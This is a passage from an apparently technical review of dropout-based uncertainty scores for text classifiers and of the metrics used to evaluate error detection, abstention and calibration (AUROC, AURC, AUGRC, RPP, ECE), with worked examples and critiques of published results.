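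Gal, Islam and Ghahramani found a much larger difference between scores when choosing which images of handwritten digits to label next. They counted the labelled images a classifier needed to reach a 5% error rate. It needed 335 with mutual information, 355 with predictive entropy, and 695 with the average standard deviation of the class probabilities, which is closely related to probability variance. Choosing at random took 835. This result is only a reason for caution about variance, because a score that is poor at choosing training examples may still be adequate for detecting errors.

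### Two labels, one ranking

With two labels, predictive entropy and sampled maximum probability always rank texts in the same order, just as single-pass entropy and the softmax response do. Let m be the sampled maximum probability, which lies between 0.5 and 1. The averaged probabilities are then m and 1 − m, and the predictive entropy is

h(m) = −m ln m − (1 − m) ln(1 − m)

The slope of entropy with respect to m is ln((1 − m)/m), which is negative whenever m is above 0.5, so a text with a higher m always has a lower entropy. Any measure that depends only on the order of the texts, such as error-detection AUROC or selective risk at a given coverage, is therefore the same whether the texts are ranked by entropy or by m.

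Khallaf and Sharoff's results on simple and complex sentences support this. The AUROC was 0.70 for both single-pass scores and 0.65 for both sampled scores on the English sentences, and 0.64 and 0.63 on the Arabic sentences. The calibration errors did differ, because calibration depends on a score's values as well as on how it ranks the sentences. On the Arabic sentences, the error was 0.16 for sampled maximum probability and 0.24 for predictive entropy.

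With three labels the proof fails, because the top probability no longer determines how the remaining probability is divided. Suppose one customer message has averaged probabilities of (0.50, 0.48, 0.02) and another has (0.60, 0.20, 0.20). The first is more doubtful by sampled maximum probability, but the second is more doubtful by predictive entropy, at 0.95 nats against 0.78.

If these probabilities were correct, the predicted label would be wrong half the time for the first message and 40% of the time for the second, so sampled maximum probability would rank the two messages correctly and entropy would not. In general, no score can rank errors better than the top probability when the probabilities are correct. Entropy also reflects how many other labels are plausible, which does not change the chance that the chosen label is wrong. Entropy can rank errors better than the top probability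 only when the probabilities are inaccurate, as they usually are in real networks.

In tests on images with 50 dropout passes, Jaeger and colleagues found that the gap with many classes can be noticeable or negligible. On a medical dataset with two classes, a convolutional network (a standard design for images) had an AUROC of 90.6% with either score, as the proof requires. On a dataset with 100 classes, the same kind of network reached 87.5% with sampled maximum probability and 85.6% with predictive entropy. A transformer on the same 100 classes reached 91.2% and 91.1%, respectively.

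### When averaging changes the order

Dropout passes can improve a ranking only if they change it. A simple model of two-label classification shows when that happens. Let z be the logit of the first label minus the logit of the second, so that a single pass gives the first label a probability of

sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Suppose that dropout adds normally distributed noise to z, with mean zero and standard deviation s. Wang and Manning (2013), in *Fast dropout training*, used a normal approximation of this kind to avoid sampling masks during training. They justified it by the central limit theorem, which states that a sum of many small independent random quantities is roughly normal. The approximation is natural for dropout in the last layer, where z is a sum of 768 contributions that the mask keeps or removes, but it is only an assumption for dropout in every layer.

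The average of sigmoid(z) under this noise has no exact formula, but a good approximation takes three steps:

1. Replace the sigmoid with Φ, the cumulative curve of the standard normal distribution. The two are close if sigmoid(x) ≈ Φ(x√(π/8)), a scaling that gives them the same slope at zero.
2. Average Φ over the noise. Houlsby and colleagues use the exact result for a normal quantity with mean μ and variance σ², which is Φ(μ/√(1 + σ²)). It holds because Φ(f) is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below f. If f is itself noisy, the two variances add up to 1 + σ².
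3. Put μ = z√(π/8) and σ² = πs²/8, then change Φ back into a sigmoid.

The result is

average probability ≈ sigmoid(z / √(1 + πs²/8))

Averaging therefore pulls the probability towards 0.5, and more noise pulls it further. An s of 0.5 shrinks the logit by about 5%, and an s of 2 by 38%. The sign of z stays the same, so the predicted label does too.

If s is the same for every text, the averaged probability rises with z, as the single-pass probability does. Averaging makes every answer less confident but leaves the texts in the same order as in the noise-free pass. Predictive entropy is therefore higher than single-pass entropy on every text, but it is no better at separating errors from correct answers.

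The order can change when s varies. Suppose one text has z = 3 and s = 2, and another has z = 2.2 and s = 0.5:

| | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| Single-pass probability | 0.953 | 0.900 |
| Single-pass entropy | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Averaged probability | 0.867 | 0.891 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.39 | 0.34 |

The classifier is more confident about the first text than the second in the single pass, but less confident after averaging. Numerical integration gives the same order (0.870 and 0.891), so the approximation did not cause the reversal. The reversal improves the ranking if the classifier mislabeled only the first text, and worsens it if it mislabeled only the second. In this model, dropout therefore improves the ranking only if the noise varies between texts and tends to be larger on errors than on correct answers with a similar logit.

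This may help explain why ordinary dropout in the last layer did so little for ELECTRA. At a dropout rate of 0.1, s is one third of the square root of the summed squares of the contributions to z. If one text's contributions are twice as large as another's, its z and s both double, and the formula still gives it the more confident average. Noise that grows in proportion to the logit therefore cannot change which text ranks as more confident. Dropout in the earlier layers changes how the network processes the text, so its noise can depend more on the wording.

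Mutual information depends more on the single pass than its definition suggests. For small s, it is approximately s²q(1 − q)/2, where q is the single-pass probability. If the noise is equal on every text, this value is highest at q = 0.5 and falls as q approaches 0 or 1, so mutual information also ranks texts in the single-pass order. A good AUROC for mutual information therefore does not prove that the dropout passes add information beyond the single pass.

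The model has two limits. With dropout in many layers, the noisy logits may not be centred on the single-pass logit, and a shift that differs between texts can change the order even if s does not. With three or more labels, making every answer less confident can also reorder the entropies by itself. For example, two texts with probabilities (0.495, 0.495, 0.01) and (0.75, 0.125, 0.125) have entropies of 0.742 and 0.736. Halving all the logits raises these to 0.891 and 1.000, which reverses their order. With three or more labels, a change in the entropy ranking is therefore weak evidence that the dropout noise tracks errors.

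### Counting votes

Vote entropy uses only the label that each pass chooses. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Uncertainty in Document Classification*, proposed it under the name "dropout-entropy" for deciding which documents to hand to people. Their main classifier was a small convolutional network with one dropout layer, which they ran 100 times per document. The score takes four steps:

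1. Count how many passes chose each label.
2. If there are more than ten labels, keep only the largest counts, usually for two thirds of the labels, and set the rest to zero. This is meant to remove stray votes.
3. Divide each count by the total of the remaining counts, which gives the shares vₖ.
4. Compute −Σₖ vₖ ln vₖ.

With 20 labels, the second step keeps about 13 counts, so it has no effect unless the votes are spread over more labels than that. The paper's worked example gives an entropy of 0.401 when all 50 passes predict the same label, but the formula gives zero.

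On the double-charge message, two passes voted for billing and one for technical fault. The dissenting pass favoured technical fault by only 0.47 to 0.45, but its vote counts as much as if it had given that label 0.99. With two labels, vote entropy reaches its maximum of 0.693 whether the first label's probability alternates between 0.51 and 0.49 or between 0.99 and 0.01. Vote entropy can also understate uncertainty. If every pass gives the first label 0.55, vote entropy is zero, while predictive entropy is 0.688, almost the maximum.

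An overconfident network often has logits that are too large. Multiplying all of them by the same positive number changes every probability but no vote, so vote entropy, which discards the probabilities, is unaffected by that kind of overconfidence. It still depends on the noise. In the two-label model above, the long-run share of votes for the first label is Φ(z/s), so if s is equal for all texts, vote entropy also eventually ranks them in the same order as the single pass, apart from ties.

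Ties in vote entropy between texts are a serious problem when the number of passes is small. With two labels and ten passes, the minority label can get zero to five votes, so vote entropy has only six possible values. Twenty passes allow 11 values and 100 passes allow 51. Many texts are likely to tie at zero. If each pass has a 5% chance of choosing the less likely label, ten passes are unanimous 60% of the time, compared with 0.6% for 100 passes.

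A threshold on vote entropy cannot separate texts with tied scores. If 800 of 1,000 messages have unanimous votes, a support team that can read 300 messages can start with the 200 that have split votes, but it cannot use vote entropy to choose the other 100. Predictive entropy, computed from the same passes, can break the ties.

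## Measuring error detection and abstention

Researchers test an uncertainty score on texts whose correct labels they know. They mark each of the classifier's predicted labels as right or wrong, sort the texts by the score and measure how well the sorting separates errors from correct answers. There are many such measures, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose ten texts are sorted from lowest to highest entropy, and the classifier mislabels the fourth, eighth and tenth. At 40% coverage, it answers the first four texts and abstains on the rest.

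| Texts answered | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest label | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Selective risk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

### Counting pairs

The error-detection AUROC compares every error with every correct answer. Three errors and seven correct answers make 21 pairs. Among the errors, the fourth text has higher entropy than three of the correct answers, the eighth than six, and the tenth than all seven. Entropy puts 16 pairs in the right order, so the AUROC is 16/21 = 0.76. A tied pair counts as half.

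Some papers instead compare the average entropy of wrong and right answers. A gap between these averages does not show that entropy separates the two groups well, because they can still overlap heavily. *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification* (2026), which concerns vegetation data rather than text, reports a mean dropout entropy of 1.79 for wrong answers and 1.51 for right ones. The p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰ is strong evidence that the AUROC is above 0.5, but it does not indicate by how much. The averages are 0.72 standard deviations apart. If both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, the AUROC would be about 0.69, and a threshold that withheld 20% of the correct answers would catch about 45% of the errors.

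Error detection can be better even when the gap in average entropy between errors and correct answers is smaller. *DRU-Mixer* (2026), a detector of epileptic discharges in brain recordings, had average entropies of 0.169 on errors and 0.012 on correct answers. That gap is little more than half the gap in the vegetation study, but the AUROC was 0.89 because the entropies of the correct answers were clustered near zero.

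### Risk at each coverage

Unlike AUROC, the risk–coverage curve reflects the classifier's error rate. It plots selective risk against coverage, as in the bottom row of the table. On the ten texts, selective risk is 0.14 at 70% coverage, 0.25 at 80% and 0.30 at 100%. The curve need not rise steadily, and here it falls between 40% and 70% coverage because the classifier adds three correct answers to a set that already contains an error.

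AURC summarises the curve as the average selective risk over all N coverages:

AURC = (1/N) Σₖ Rₖ

where Rₖ is the selective risk after answering the k texts with the lowest entropy. For the ten texts it is 0.153. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets AURC as the error rate to expect if someone picks the coverage at random, with every coverage equally likely. Few users would do that. A support team that can read one message in five will run its classifier at 80% coverage, but AURC gives the risk at 10% coverage just as much weight. Papers can therefore usefully report single points on the curve as well. On chest X-ray questions (image and text), Sadanandan and Behzadan found that the single pass could answer 88.5% of questions at an error rate of 5%, and adapter dropout 88.4%.

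An AURC of 0.153 is hard to interpret without knowing the values for random and perfect rankings. If the ten texts were in random order, the expected risk would be 0.30 at every coverage, so the expected AURC would also be 0.30. A perfect ranking would put the three errors last and have an AURC of 0.065. This is above zero because the average includes the coverages at which those three texts are answered.

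Excess AURC is the actual AURC minus that of a perfect ranking, here 0.153 − 0.065 = 0.088. The subtraction only partly removes the effect of the classifier's accuracy, although it is meant to isolate the quality of the ranking, and *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) uses it for that purpose. On a large test set with error rate e, a perfect ranking has an AURC of about e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e). A random ranking therefore has an excess AURC of 0.25 when 30% of the predicted labels are wrong and 0.09 when 10% are wrong, although it is equally useless in both cases.

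Normalised AURC corrects this by fixing both ends of the scale:

(random − actual) / (random − perfect) = (0.300 − 0.153) / (0.300 − 0.065) = 0.62

A random ranking now scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1, whatever the error rate. Some papers report the complement, which is excess AURC divided by the same denominator. Its value here is 0.38, and lower is better.

### The weight of the most confident errors

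AURC can also be written as a sum over the errors, as in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026). An error in position k raises the selective risk at every coverage from k to N, so it adds

(1/N) (1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/N)

The fourth text adds 0.110 to AURC, the eighth 0.034 and the tenth 0.010, so the error on the fourth text accounts for 72% of the total. If that error had the lowest entropy instead of the fourth lowest, it would add 0.293, and AURC would rise to 0.337, worse than the 0.30 expected from a random order. AUROC would fall only to 13/21, or 0.62, still better than random.

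In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) regard this as a defect and replace selective risk with generalised risk, which divides the number of errors among the answered texts by the number of all texts, including those withheld. At 40% coverage, the selective risk on the ten texts is 1/4 and the generalised risk is 1/10. AUGRC, the area under the curve of generalised risk against coverage, is 0.095 for the ten texts. On a test set of 1,000 texts ranked by confidence, an error on the top text counts about twice as much as an error on the middle one in AUGRC, and about 11 times as much in AURC.

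AUGRC also has an exact link to accuracy a and AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

With a = 0.7, the two terms are 0.050 and 0.045. Improving accuracy or AUROC while the other stays the same always lowers AUGRC, but not always AURC.

In an image classification example from Traub and colleagues, MC dropout with predictive entropy had a better AURC than another method that was more accurate and ranked its errors better. A few very confident errors among the other method's 446 were enough to reverse the comparison, and they were on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 scores on five of six image datasets.

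The criticism is persuasive where test labels are noisy, as they often are in sentiment data. Still, extra weight on confident errors suits a service that will answer only when its confidence is very high. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, tested entropy scores without dropout on question answering with language models. With one model on biomedical questions, no entropy threshold brought the error rate down to 15% while leaving a useful share of questions answered. They argue that a strong AUROC does not guarantee reliable abstention when the error target is strict. Three of the researchers who proposed AUGRC, Jaeger, Lüth and Bungert, had recommended AURC as the main measure two years earlier. Reporting both AURC and AUGRC takes almost no extra work, and a large disagreement between them is a reason to read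 the most confident errors one by one.

### Measures that shift with the error rate

A high AUROC can be misleading when errors are rare. Suppose a threshold withholds 80% of the errors and 10% of the correct answers. If 30% of 1,000 labels are wrong, it withholds 240 errors and 70 correct answers. If 1% are wrong, it withholds 8 errors and 99 correct answers, so a reviewer would find an error in only about one of every 13 withheld texts. AUROC does not reflect this difference because it is computed from the hit rate and false-alarm rate, which are the same in both cases.

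The area under the precision–recall curve is meant to fix this. Errors are the cases to find, and texts are withheld one at a time, starting with the most uncertain. Precision is the share of withheld texts that are errors, and recall is the share of all errors that have been withheld. In the ten-text example, the errors are the first, third and seventh most uncertain texts, so the precision when each is reached is 1, 2/3 and 3/7. The average of these three values, a common estimate of the area, is 0.70.

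A random score has a precision–recall area close to the error rate, so the area tends to fall when a classifier makes fewer errors. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) notes that this makes classifiers with different error rates hard to compare. In *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) trained BERT to detect toxic comments, first in the usual way and then with focal loss, which gives less weight to easy examples. On Wikipedia comments, focal loss lowered the error rate from 7.7% to 5.2% and the area from 0.405 to 0.380. They interpret the lower area as a decline in the quality of the uncertainty score. But fewer errors would have lowered the area even if the score had separated errors from correct answers just as well, so the result does not establish that the score got worse.

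Papers also differ in whether they treat errors or correct answers as the class to find. With correct answers as that class, the area for the ten texts is 0.90, and a random score would get about 0.70. Gu and Hopkins use this version in an example with two classifiers, one right on six of ten texts and the other on nine. Their confidence scores have almost the same area, 0.863 and 0.865. Random scores would average about 0.64 for the weaker classifier and 0.91 for the stronger one, so the weaker classifier's score is informative and the stronger one's is worse than random.

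Reversed pair proportion (RPP) comes from Xin, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *The Art of Abstention*. It counts the pairs in which an error has more confidence than a correct answer and divides by the square of the number of texts. The ten texts have 21 − 16 = 5 reversed pairs, so RPP is 5/100 = 0.05. Lower is better. The measure is meant to isolate the confidence score from the classifier, but apart from ties it equals

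RPP = (1 − AUROC) · a(1 − a)

which is also the first term of AUGRC. An accurate classifier has few pairs of an error and a correct answer, and therefore a low RPP even with a poor score.

RPP's dependence on accuracy can change the conclusion of a comparison between networks. Xin and colleagues found that larger, more accurate networks also had lower RPP, and concluded that their confidence scores were better. On a task with three labels (whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither), RPP fell from 2.55% for BERT-base to 2.45% for BERT-large, while accuracy rose from 84.9% to 86.4%. By the formula, these figures correspond to an AUROC of 0.80 for BERT-base and 0.79 for BERT-large, so the larger network's RPP was lower because it made fewer errors, not because it ranked them better.

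Gu and Hopkins fixed RPP by dividing the number of reversed pairs by the number of pairs that could have been reversed. They subtract the result from 1 to get a measure they call refinement, which is 1 − 5/21 = 0.76 for the ten texts. Refinement equals AUROC when there are no ties. Ties make it too high because the formula does not penalise tied pairs, so a score that was the same for every text would get a perfect refinement of 1.

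*Ensemble Distribution Distillation* uses the prediction rejection ratio, another measure related to AUROC. It is based on a curve of the errors that remain as a perfect reviewer corrects answers, starting with the most uncertain. The area under the curve is normalised so that a random order scores 0 and a perfect order scores 1. For the ten texts, the ratio is 0.52. When answers are simply right or wrong, the ratio equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so it adds no information to a paper that already reports AUROC.

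### When averaging changes the labels

Averaging dropout passes can change a predicted label as well as its score. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) points out that every classifier has its own set of errors and therefore its own detection problem, and concludes that AUROC cannot be used to compare error detection between classifiers. This applies to the single pass and the average of the passes whenever they disagree on a label, because they then count as two classifiers.

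Disagreements are most likely on texts where two labels are nearly tied, and those texts usually have high entropy. In the table below, the ten texts stay in the same order and one label changes at a time.

| | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 70% | 0.76 | 0.153 | 0.095 |
| Averaging corrects the tenth text | 80% | 0.56 | 0.143 | 0.090 |
| Averaging spoils the ninth text | 60% | 0.88 | 0.174 | 0.110 |

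Correcting the classifier's label for the tenth text removes an easily detected error, so AUROC falls sharply. Making its label for the ninth text wrong adds an easily detected error, so AUROC rises. AURC and AUGRC correctly improve in the first case and worsen in the second, but an improvement in either metric can come from more accurate labels or a better ranking. A lower AURC for MC dropout is therefore not enough to show that entropy detects errors better, since averaging may only have made the classifier slightly more accurate.

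*Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation and Its Application* (2019) warns that using AUROC to compare different classifiers can encourage researchers to sacrifice accuracy. *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) replies that AUROC does not simply reward bad classifiers, since its rank correlation with accuracy was only 0.03 among 484 image classifiers. This result is reassuring for broad surveys but less relevant to comparing one network's single pass with its dropout average, where the expected difference is small and a few changes in predicted labels could produce it.

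The simplest remedy is to keep the labels fixed. Gu and Hopkins took every label from a run with dropout off and used the dropout passes only to score those labels. Every score is then tested on the same errors, so AUROC compares the scores fairly. A second comparison can use the averaged labels and report accuracy alongside AURC or AUGRC to show which complete system makes fewer mistakes.

The two comparisons can favour different methods. Jaeger and colleagues examined ConfidNet, which trains an extra network component to predict whether an image classifier is right. They confirmed its developers' finding that it had a higher AUROC than sampled maximum probability. But the dropout classifier was more accurate, and on a dataset with 100 classes it had a better AURC, at 0.067 against 0.073 for ConfidNet.

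### Accuracy when people label the rest

"Accuracy after rejecting 30%" can mean the classifier's accuracy on the texts it answers, or the accuracy of the whole system when a person labels the rejected texts. In the ten-text example, the classifier answers seven texts and gets six right, so its accuracy on the answered texts is 86%. If a person labels the other three correctly, nine of the ten final labels are right, and the whole system's accuracy is 90%. At 80% coverage, the two accuracies are 75% and 80%.

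Kivlichan and colleagues use the second meaning, with a simulated moderator who is always right:

system accuracy = classifier accuracy + share reviewed × review efficiency

Review efficiency is the share of reviewed texts that the classifier labelled wrongly. At 70% coverage it is 2/3, and the formula gives 0.70 + 0.30 × 2/3 = 0.90. The generalised risk is the share of all texts that remain wrongly labelled, here one in ten.

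Human review can raise system accuracy even if the uncertainty score is uninformative. A perfect reviewer who read three random texts out of ten would raise the expected accuracy from 70% to 79%, so selecting texts by entropy accounts for only the rise from 79% to 90%. Random selection would leave the expected accuracy on the answered texts at 70%. Real reviewers also make mistakes. If the reviewer labelled 90% of texts correctly, the system's expected accuracy would be 87%.

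### How much of a difference is chance

The precision of an AUROC depends mainly on the number of errors, and a good classifier makes few. Consider a test set of 872 texts with 52 errors and an AUROC of 0.85. Under a standard approximation, the variance of the estimate is

0.059 / (number of errors) + 0.017 / (number of correct answers)

which gives a standard error of about 0.03. A 95% interval runs from roughly 0.78 to 0.92. Almost all of the variance comes from the first term, so adding thousands of texts that the classifier gets right would hardly narrow the interval. Halving its width would take about 200 errors.

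Two scores on the same texts can have overlapping intervals and still differ reliably, because an odd sample of texts tends to affect both in the same way. Paired resampling makes use of this:

1. Draw 872 texts at random from the test set, allowing repeats.
2. Compute the AUROC of both scores on those same texts and record the difference.
3. Repeat a thousand times or more.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

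Sadanandan and Behzadan report that the single pass led adapter dropout by 0.006 in AUROC, with a paired interval from −0.002 to 0.017. This interval rules out any sizeable advantage for dropout in that setup. Two separate intervals could not have done so, because with roughly 80 errors in the test set, each would extend about 0.05 in either direction.

When several texts come from the same person, the resampling should draw people instead of texts, because errors on one person's texts tend to be correlated. The clinical text study mentioned above resampled patients for this reason. Treating the resamples as new data is also a mistake. Traub and colleagues ran significance tests on 500 resamples of each test set, but with enough resamples even a trivial difference would pass such a test.

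Resampling texts does not account for variation between training runs. A network fine-tuned again with a different random seed, which sets the starting weights of the new layer and the order of the examples, makes somewhat different errors. Gu and Hopkins trained BERT ten times on each of six tasks and found that every score they tried varied considerably between runs. They compared each dropout score with the softmax response of the same trained network, which gave 60 paired comparisons.

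Small datasets make the problem worse. In *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts*, Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025) report normalised areas for detecting depression from essays of 0.53 ± 0.13 for the softmax response and 0.43 ± 0.28 for sampled maximum probability. The difference of 0.10 is too small, given those spreads, to justify choosing one over the other. A claim about a gain of one or two points needs at least several seeds, with a paired comparison within each.

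### Scales, signs and ties

The measures run in different directions and have different reference values, as the ten texts show.

| Measure | Ten texts | Random order | Perfect order | Better when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.76 | 0.50 | 1 | higher |
| Precision–recall area (finding errors) | 0.70 | about 0.30 on a large test set | 1 | higher |
| AURC | 0.153 | 0.300 | 0.065 | lower |
| Excess AURC | 0.088 | 0.235 | 0 | lower |
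| Normalised AURC | 0.62 | 0 | 1 | higher |
| RPP | 0.050 | 0.105 | 0 | lower |
| AUGRC | 0.095 | 0.150 | 0.045 | lower |
| Prediction rejection ratio | 0.52 | 0 | 1 | higher |

Measures with the same name can be on different scales. Jaeger and colleagues multiply AURC by 1,000. For BERT-base, Xin and colleagues report areas of 33.8 on a paraphrase task with about 400 test texts and 514.8 on the three-label task with about 9,800. An average of error rates cannot exceed 1, so these are probably sums over the texts. Dividing by the number of texts gives about 0.08 and 0.05, so the paraphrase task then has the larger area. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) plots accuracy against coverage instead of risk, so a larger area is better.

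How the area is calculated also matters on small test sets. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), an image study, joins the points of the curve with straight lines and divides the area under them by the width of the range they cover. For the ten texts this gives 0.154, or 0.138 without the division. According to the study, pooling the predictions of five separately trained classifiers can also produce a noticeably different area from averaging their five areas, because a confidence of 0.9 may not mean the same thing in each.

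In their medical text study, Vazhentsev and colleagues normalise the area so that higher is better, and use only the half of the curve where the classifier withholds up to 50% of the texts. Negative values mean that the score did worse than random abstention. For predicting whether a patient will die, they list 0.38 for the softmax response and −0.27 for entropy. Both scores should give the same ranking when there are two labels, so at least one of these figures must come from a different calculation. The two scores agree exactly on the study's five mental-health datasets.

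Ties can also make AURC unreliable, especially for vote entropy. Suppose the passes are unanimous on the first seven of the ten texts, so all seven tie at zero. AURC then depends on how the software orders them. It is 0.09 if the error among them comes last and 0.34 if it comes first. *ShiftGuard* (2026), another image study, avoids this by using the risk expected under a random order within each tied group, which gives 0.18 here.

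Rounding can create ties between scores that should differ. 32-bit arithmetic rounds probabilities extremely close to 1 up to exactly 1, so the most confident answers become indistinguishable. In Jaeger and colleagues' tests on images with ten classes, this lowered the AUROC of a transformer's softmax response from 94.9% to 85.9%. A researcher who compared dropout with that rounded baseline could attribute an improvement to dropout's repeated passes when a single pass in 64-bit arithmetic would have produced it.

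## What calibration metrics show about the score

Papers on dropout often report calibration alongside AUROC and AURC. Those two metrics depend only on how a score orders the texts, while calibration depends on the score's values, so a score can become better calibrated without becoming better at identifying errors.

### Comparing confidence with accuracy

Expected calibration error (ECE) usually takes the probability of the predicted label as the confidence. Researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence, compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of texts:

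ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) |accₘ − confₘ|

Here is an example with 1,000 messages and three bins:

| Texts in bin | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 300 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 500 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.06 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.055. A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. If a classifier is perfectly calibrated, its bins lie on the diagonal. Overconfident bins lie below it, as the last two do here. A histogram of the confidences often accompanies the diagram to show how many texts are in each bin, because a large gap in a bin of six texts matters little.

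Calibration-in-the-large is overall average confidence minus overall accuracy, so unlike ECE it takes the direction of each gap into account. In the example it is 0.850 − 0.815 = 0.035, which is lower than the ECE because the underconfident bin partly cancels the others.

The calibration slope describes how accuracy changes with confidence. Khallaf and Sharoff fit a straight line that predicts correctness (1 or 0) from confidence. The ideal slope is 1. Their slope for the softmax response on English sentences is 0.44, so accuracy rises by only 4.4 percentage points when confidence rises by 10. A slope below 1 is usually called overconfidence, although one of their two summary tables reverses the labels.

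The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence c and correctness y:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

(Another version sums the squared differences over all the labels.) Lower is better. For groups of texts that share the same confidence, it splits exactly into two parts:

Brier = Σ share × (confidence − accuracy)² + Σ share × accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

The Brier score mixes calibration with separation. Its first part is a calibration error, and its second part is small when each group of predictions is nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

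### Well calibrated and no use for abstention

Two hypothetical classifiers are each right on 80% of texts. The first has a confidence of 0.8 on every text. The second has a confidence of 0.99 when it is right and 0.98 when it is wrong.

| | Always 0.8 | 0.99 if right, 0.98 if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.19 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Calibration slope | undefined | 100 |
| Error-detection AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

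The constant classifier has the better ECE and Brier score. But if a support team withheld the least confident fifth of the texts, it would catch all of the other classifier's errors and only a random fifth of the constant classifier's. The other classifier is overconfident, with an average confidence of 0.988 and an accuracy of 0.8, even though its slope of 100 would ordinarily suggest severe underconfidence. A slope therefore needs to be read alongside the gap between average confidence and accuracy. The same classifier's ECE is 0.188 if 0.98 and 0.99 share a bin and 0.204 if they do not, so ECE also depends on the choice of bins.

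*UAT-LITE* (Hossain, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) reports a baseline classifier that was close to the constant classifier. It answered 24.6% of the medical exam questions in the MedQA dataset correctly, and its ECE was only 0.033, so its average confidence was below 0.28. If the questions had four options, as in a common version of MedQA, the top probability had to be at least 0.25, so the classifier was close to guessing and gave nearly every question the same confidence.

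### Entropy is not a probability of being right

Predictive entropy cannot go directly into the ECE formula because it rises with doubt and can exceed 1, reaching up to 3.0 nats with 20 labels. A researcher can compute ECE on the averaged probability of the predicted label, which is at least intended as the chance of being right, or convert the entropy to a number between 0 and 1 and treat that as the confidence.

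The ECE then depends on how the entropy is rescaled. A common choice is 1 − H/ln K, which for averaged probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) gives 1 − 0.325/0.693 = 0.53. If a classifier returned these probabilities for every text and was right on 90% of them, its ECE would be 0 using the top probability as confidence and 0.37 using the rescaled entropy. Dividing by the highest entropy in the test set has the further problem that each text's confidence depends on the other texts. If the highest entropy were 0.5 nats, the same text would get 0.35. These rescalings don't change the ranking of the texts, so AUROC stays the same.

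Khallaf and Sharoff define confidence as 1 minus the normalised uncertainty. The softmax response and single-pass entropy rank the study's English sentences identically but have expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 0.15 and 0.24, respectively. This difference comes from the scale of the scores, so it is no reason to prefer the softmax response as a warning of error.

Two of the paper's other scores show how much ECE and AUROC can disagree. A hybrid score, which averages a text's rank by distance from the training texts and its rank by class probability, had the best English AUROC, 0.73, but an ECE of 0.39. A score made from ranks averages about 0.5 whatever the accuracy, and the classifier was right on about 89% of the sentences. That gap probably accounts for the whole 0.39. Mutual information had the lowest ECE, 0.08, but was not much good at picking out errors, with an AUROC of only 0.61.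 Its ECE was low because its rescaled confidence averaged about 0.95, close to the classifier's accuracy.

ECE is also meaningless if it is computed from the wrong probability. In *To BAN or Not to BAN*, Miok, Škrlj and colleagues (2020) ran small attention networks with dropout on to detect hate speech. For Slovene comments, they report an accuracy of 0.59 and an ECE of 0.794. That ECE is impossible if confidence is the predicted label's probability. With two labels, this probability is at least 0.5, so ECE cannot exceed 0.41 × 1 + 0.59 × 0.5 = 0.705, which would require a confidence of 1 for every error and 0.5 for every correct answer. The most likely explanation is that they used the probability of the hate-speech label for every comment. A comment correctly labelled harmless, with a hate-speech probability of 0.02, would then count as a correct answer given with 2% confidence instead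 of 98%.

### How the metrics correlate

Khallaf and Sharoff checked whether uncertainty scores that do well on one metric also do well on another. For each of five languages, they pooled the scores' results over the five folds and computed Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, between metrics. Leaving ties aside, τ is the share of pairs of results that two metrics put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so a τ of 0.80 means they agree on 90% of pairs.

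| Metrics compared | Arabic | English | French | Hindi | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE and AUROC | −0.15 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.17 | −0.08 |
| Normalised AURC and AUROC | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Calibration slope and AUROC | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.46 |

The first row is close to zero, so knowing which of two scores had the lower ECE was almost no help in guessing which detected errors better. Because lower ECE is better, the row would be strongly negative if calibration and separation went together. Normalised AURC, which also measures ranking, mostly agreed with AUROC.

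The calibration slope falls in between, and its formula suggests why. With accuracy a, the fitted slope equals

a(1 − a) × (average confidence when right − average confidence when wrong) / (variance of confidence)

It is positive only if correct answers have higher average confidence than errors, so the slope measures some separation despite its name.

The near-zero correlations are partly due to the rescaling. Several of the scores were not probabilities to begin with, so their ECE reflects the rescaling more than the classifier. The figures therefore support only the conclusion that ECE is a poor guide for choosing among uncertainty scores. They do not rule out that a classifier with well-calibrated probabilities is better at flagging its errors than a badly calibrated one.

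### Temperature scaling

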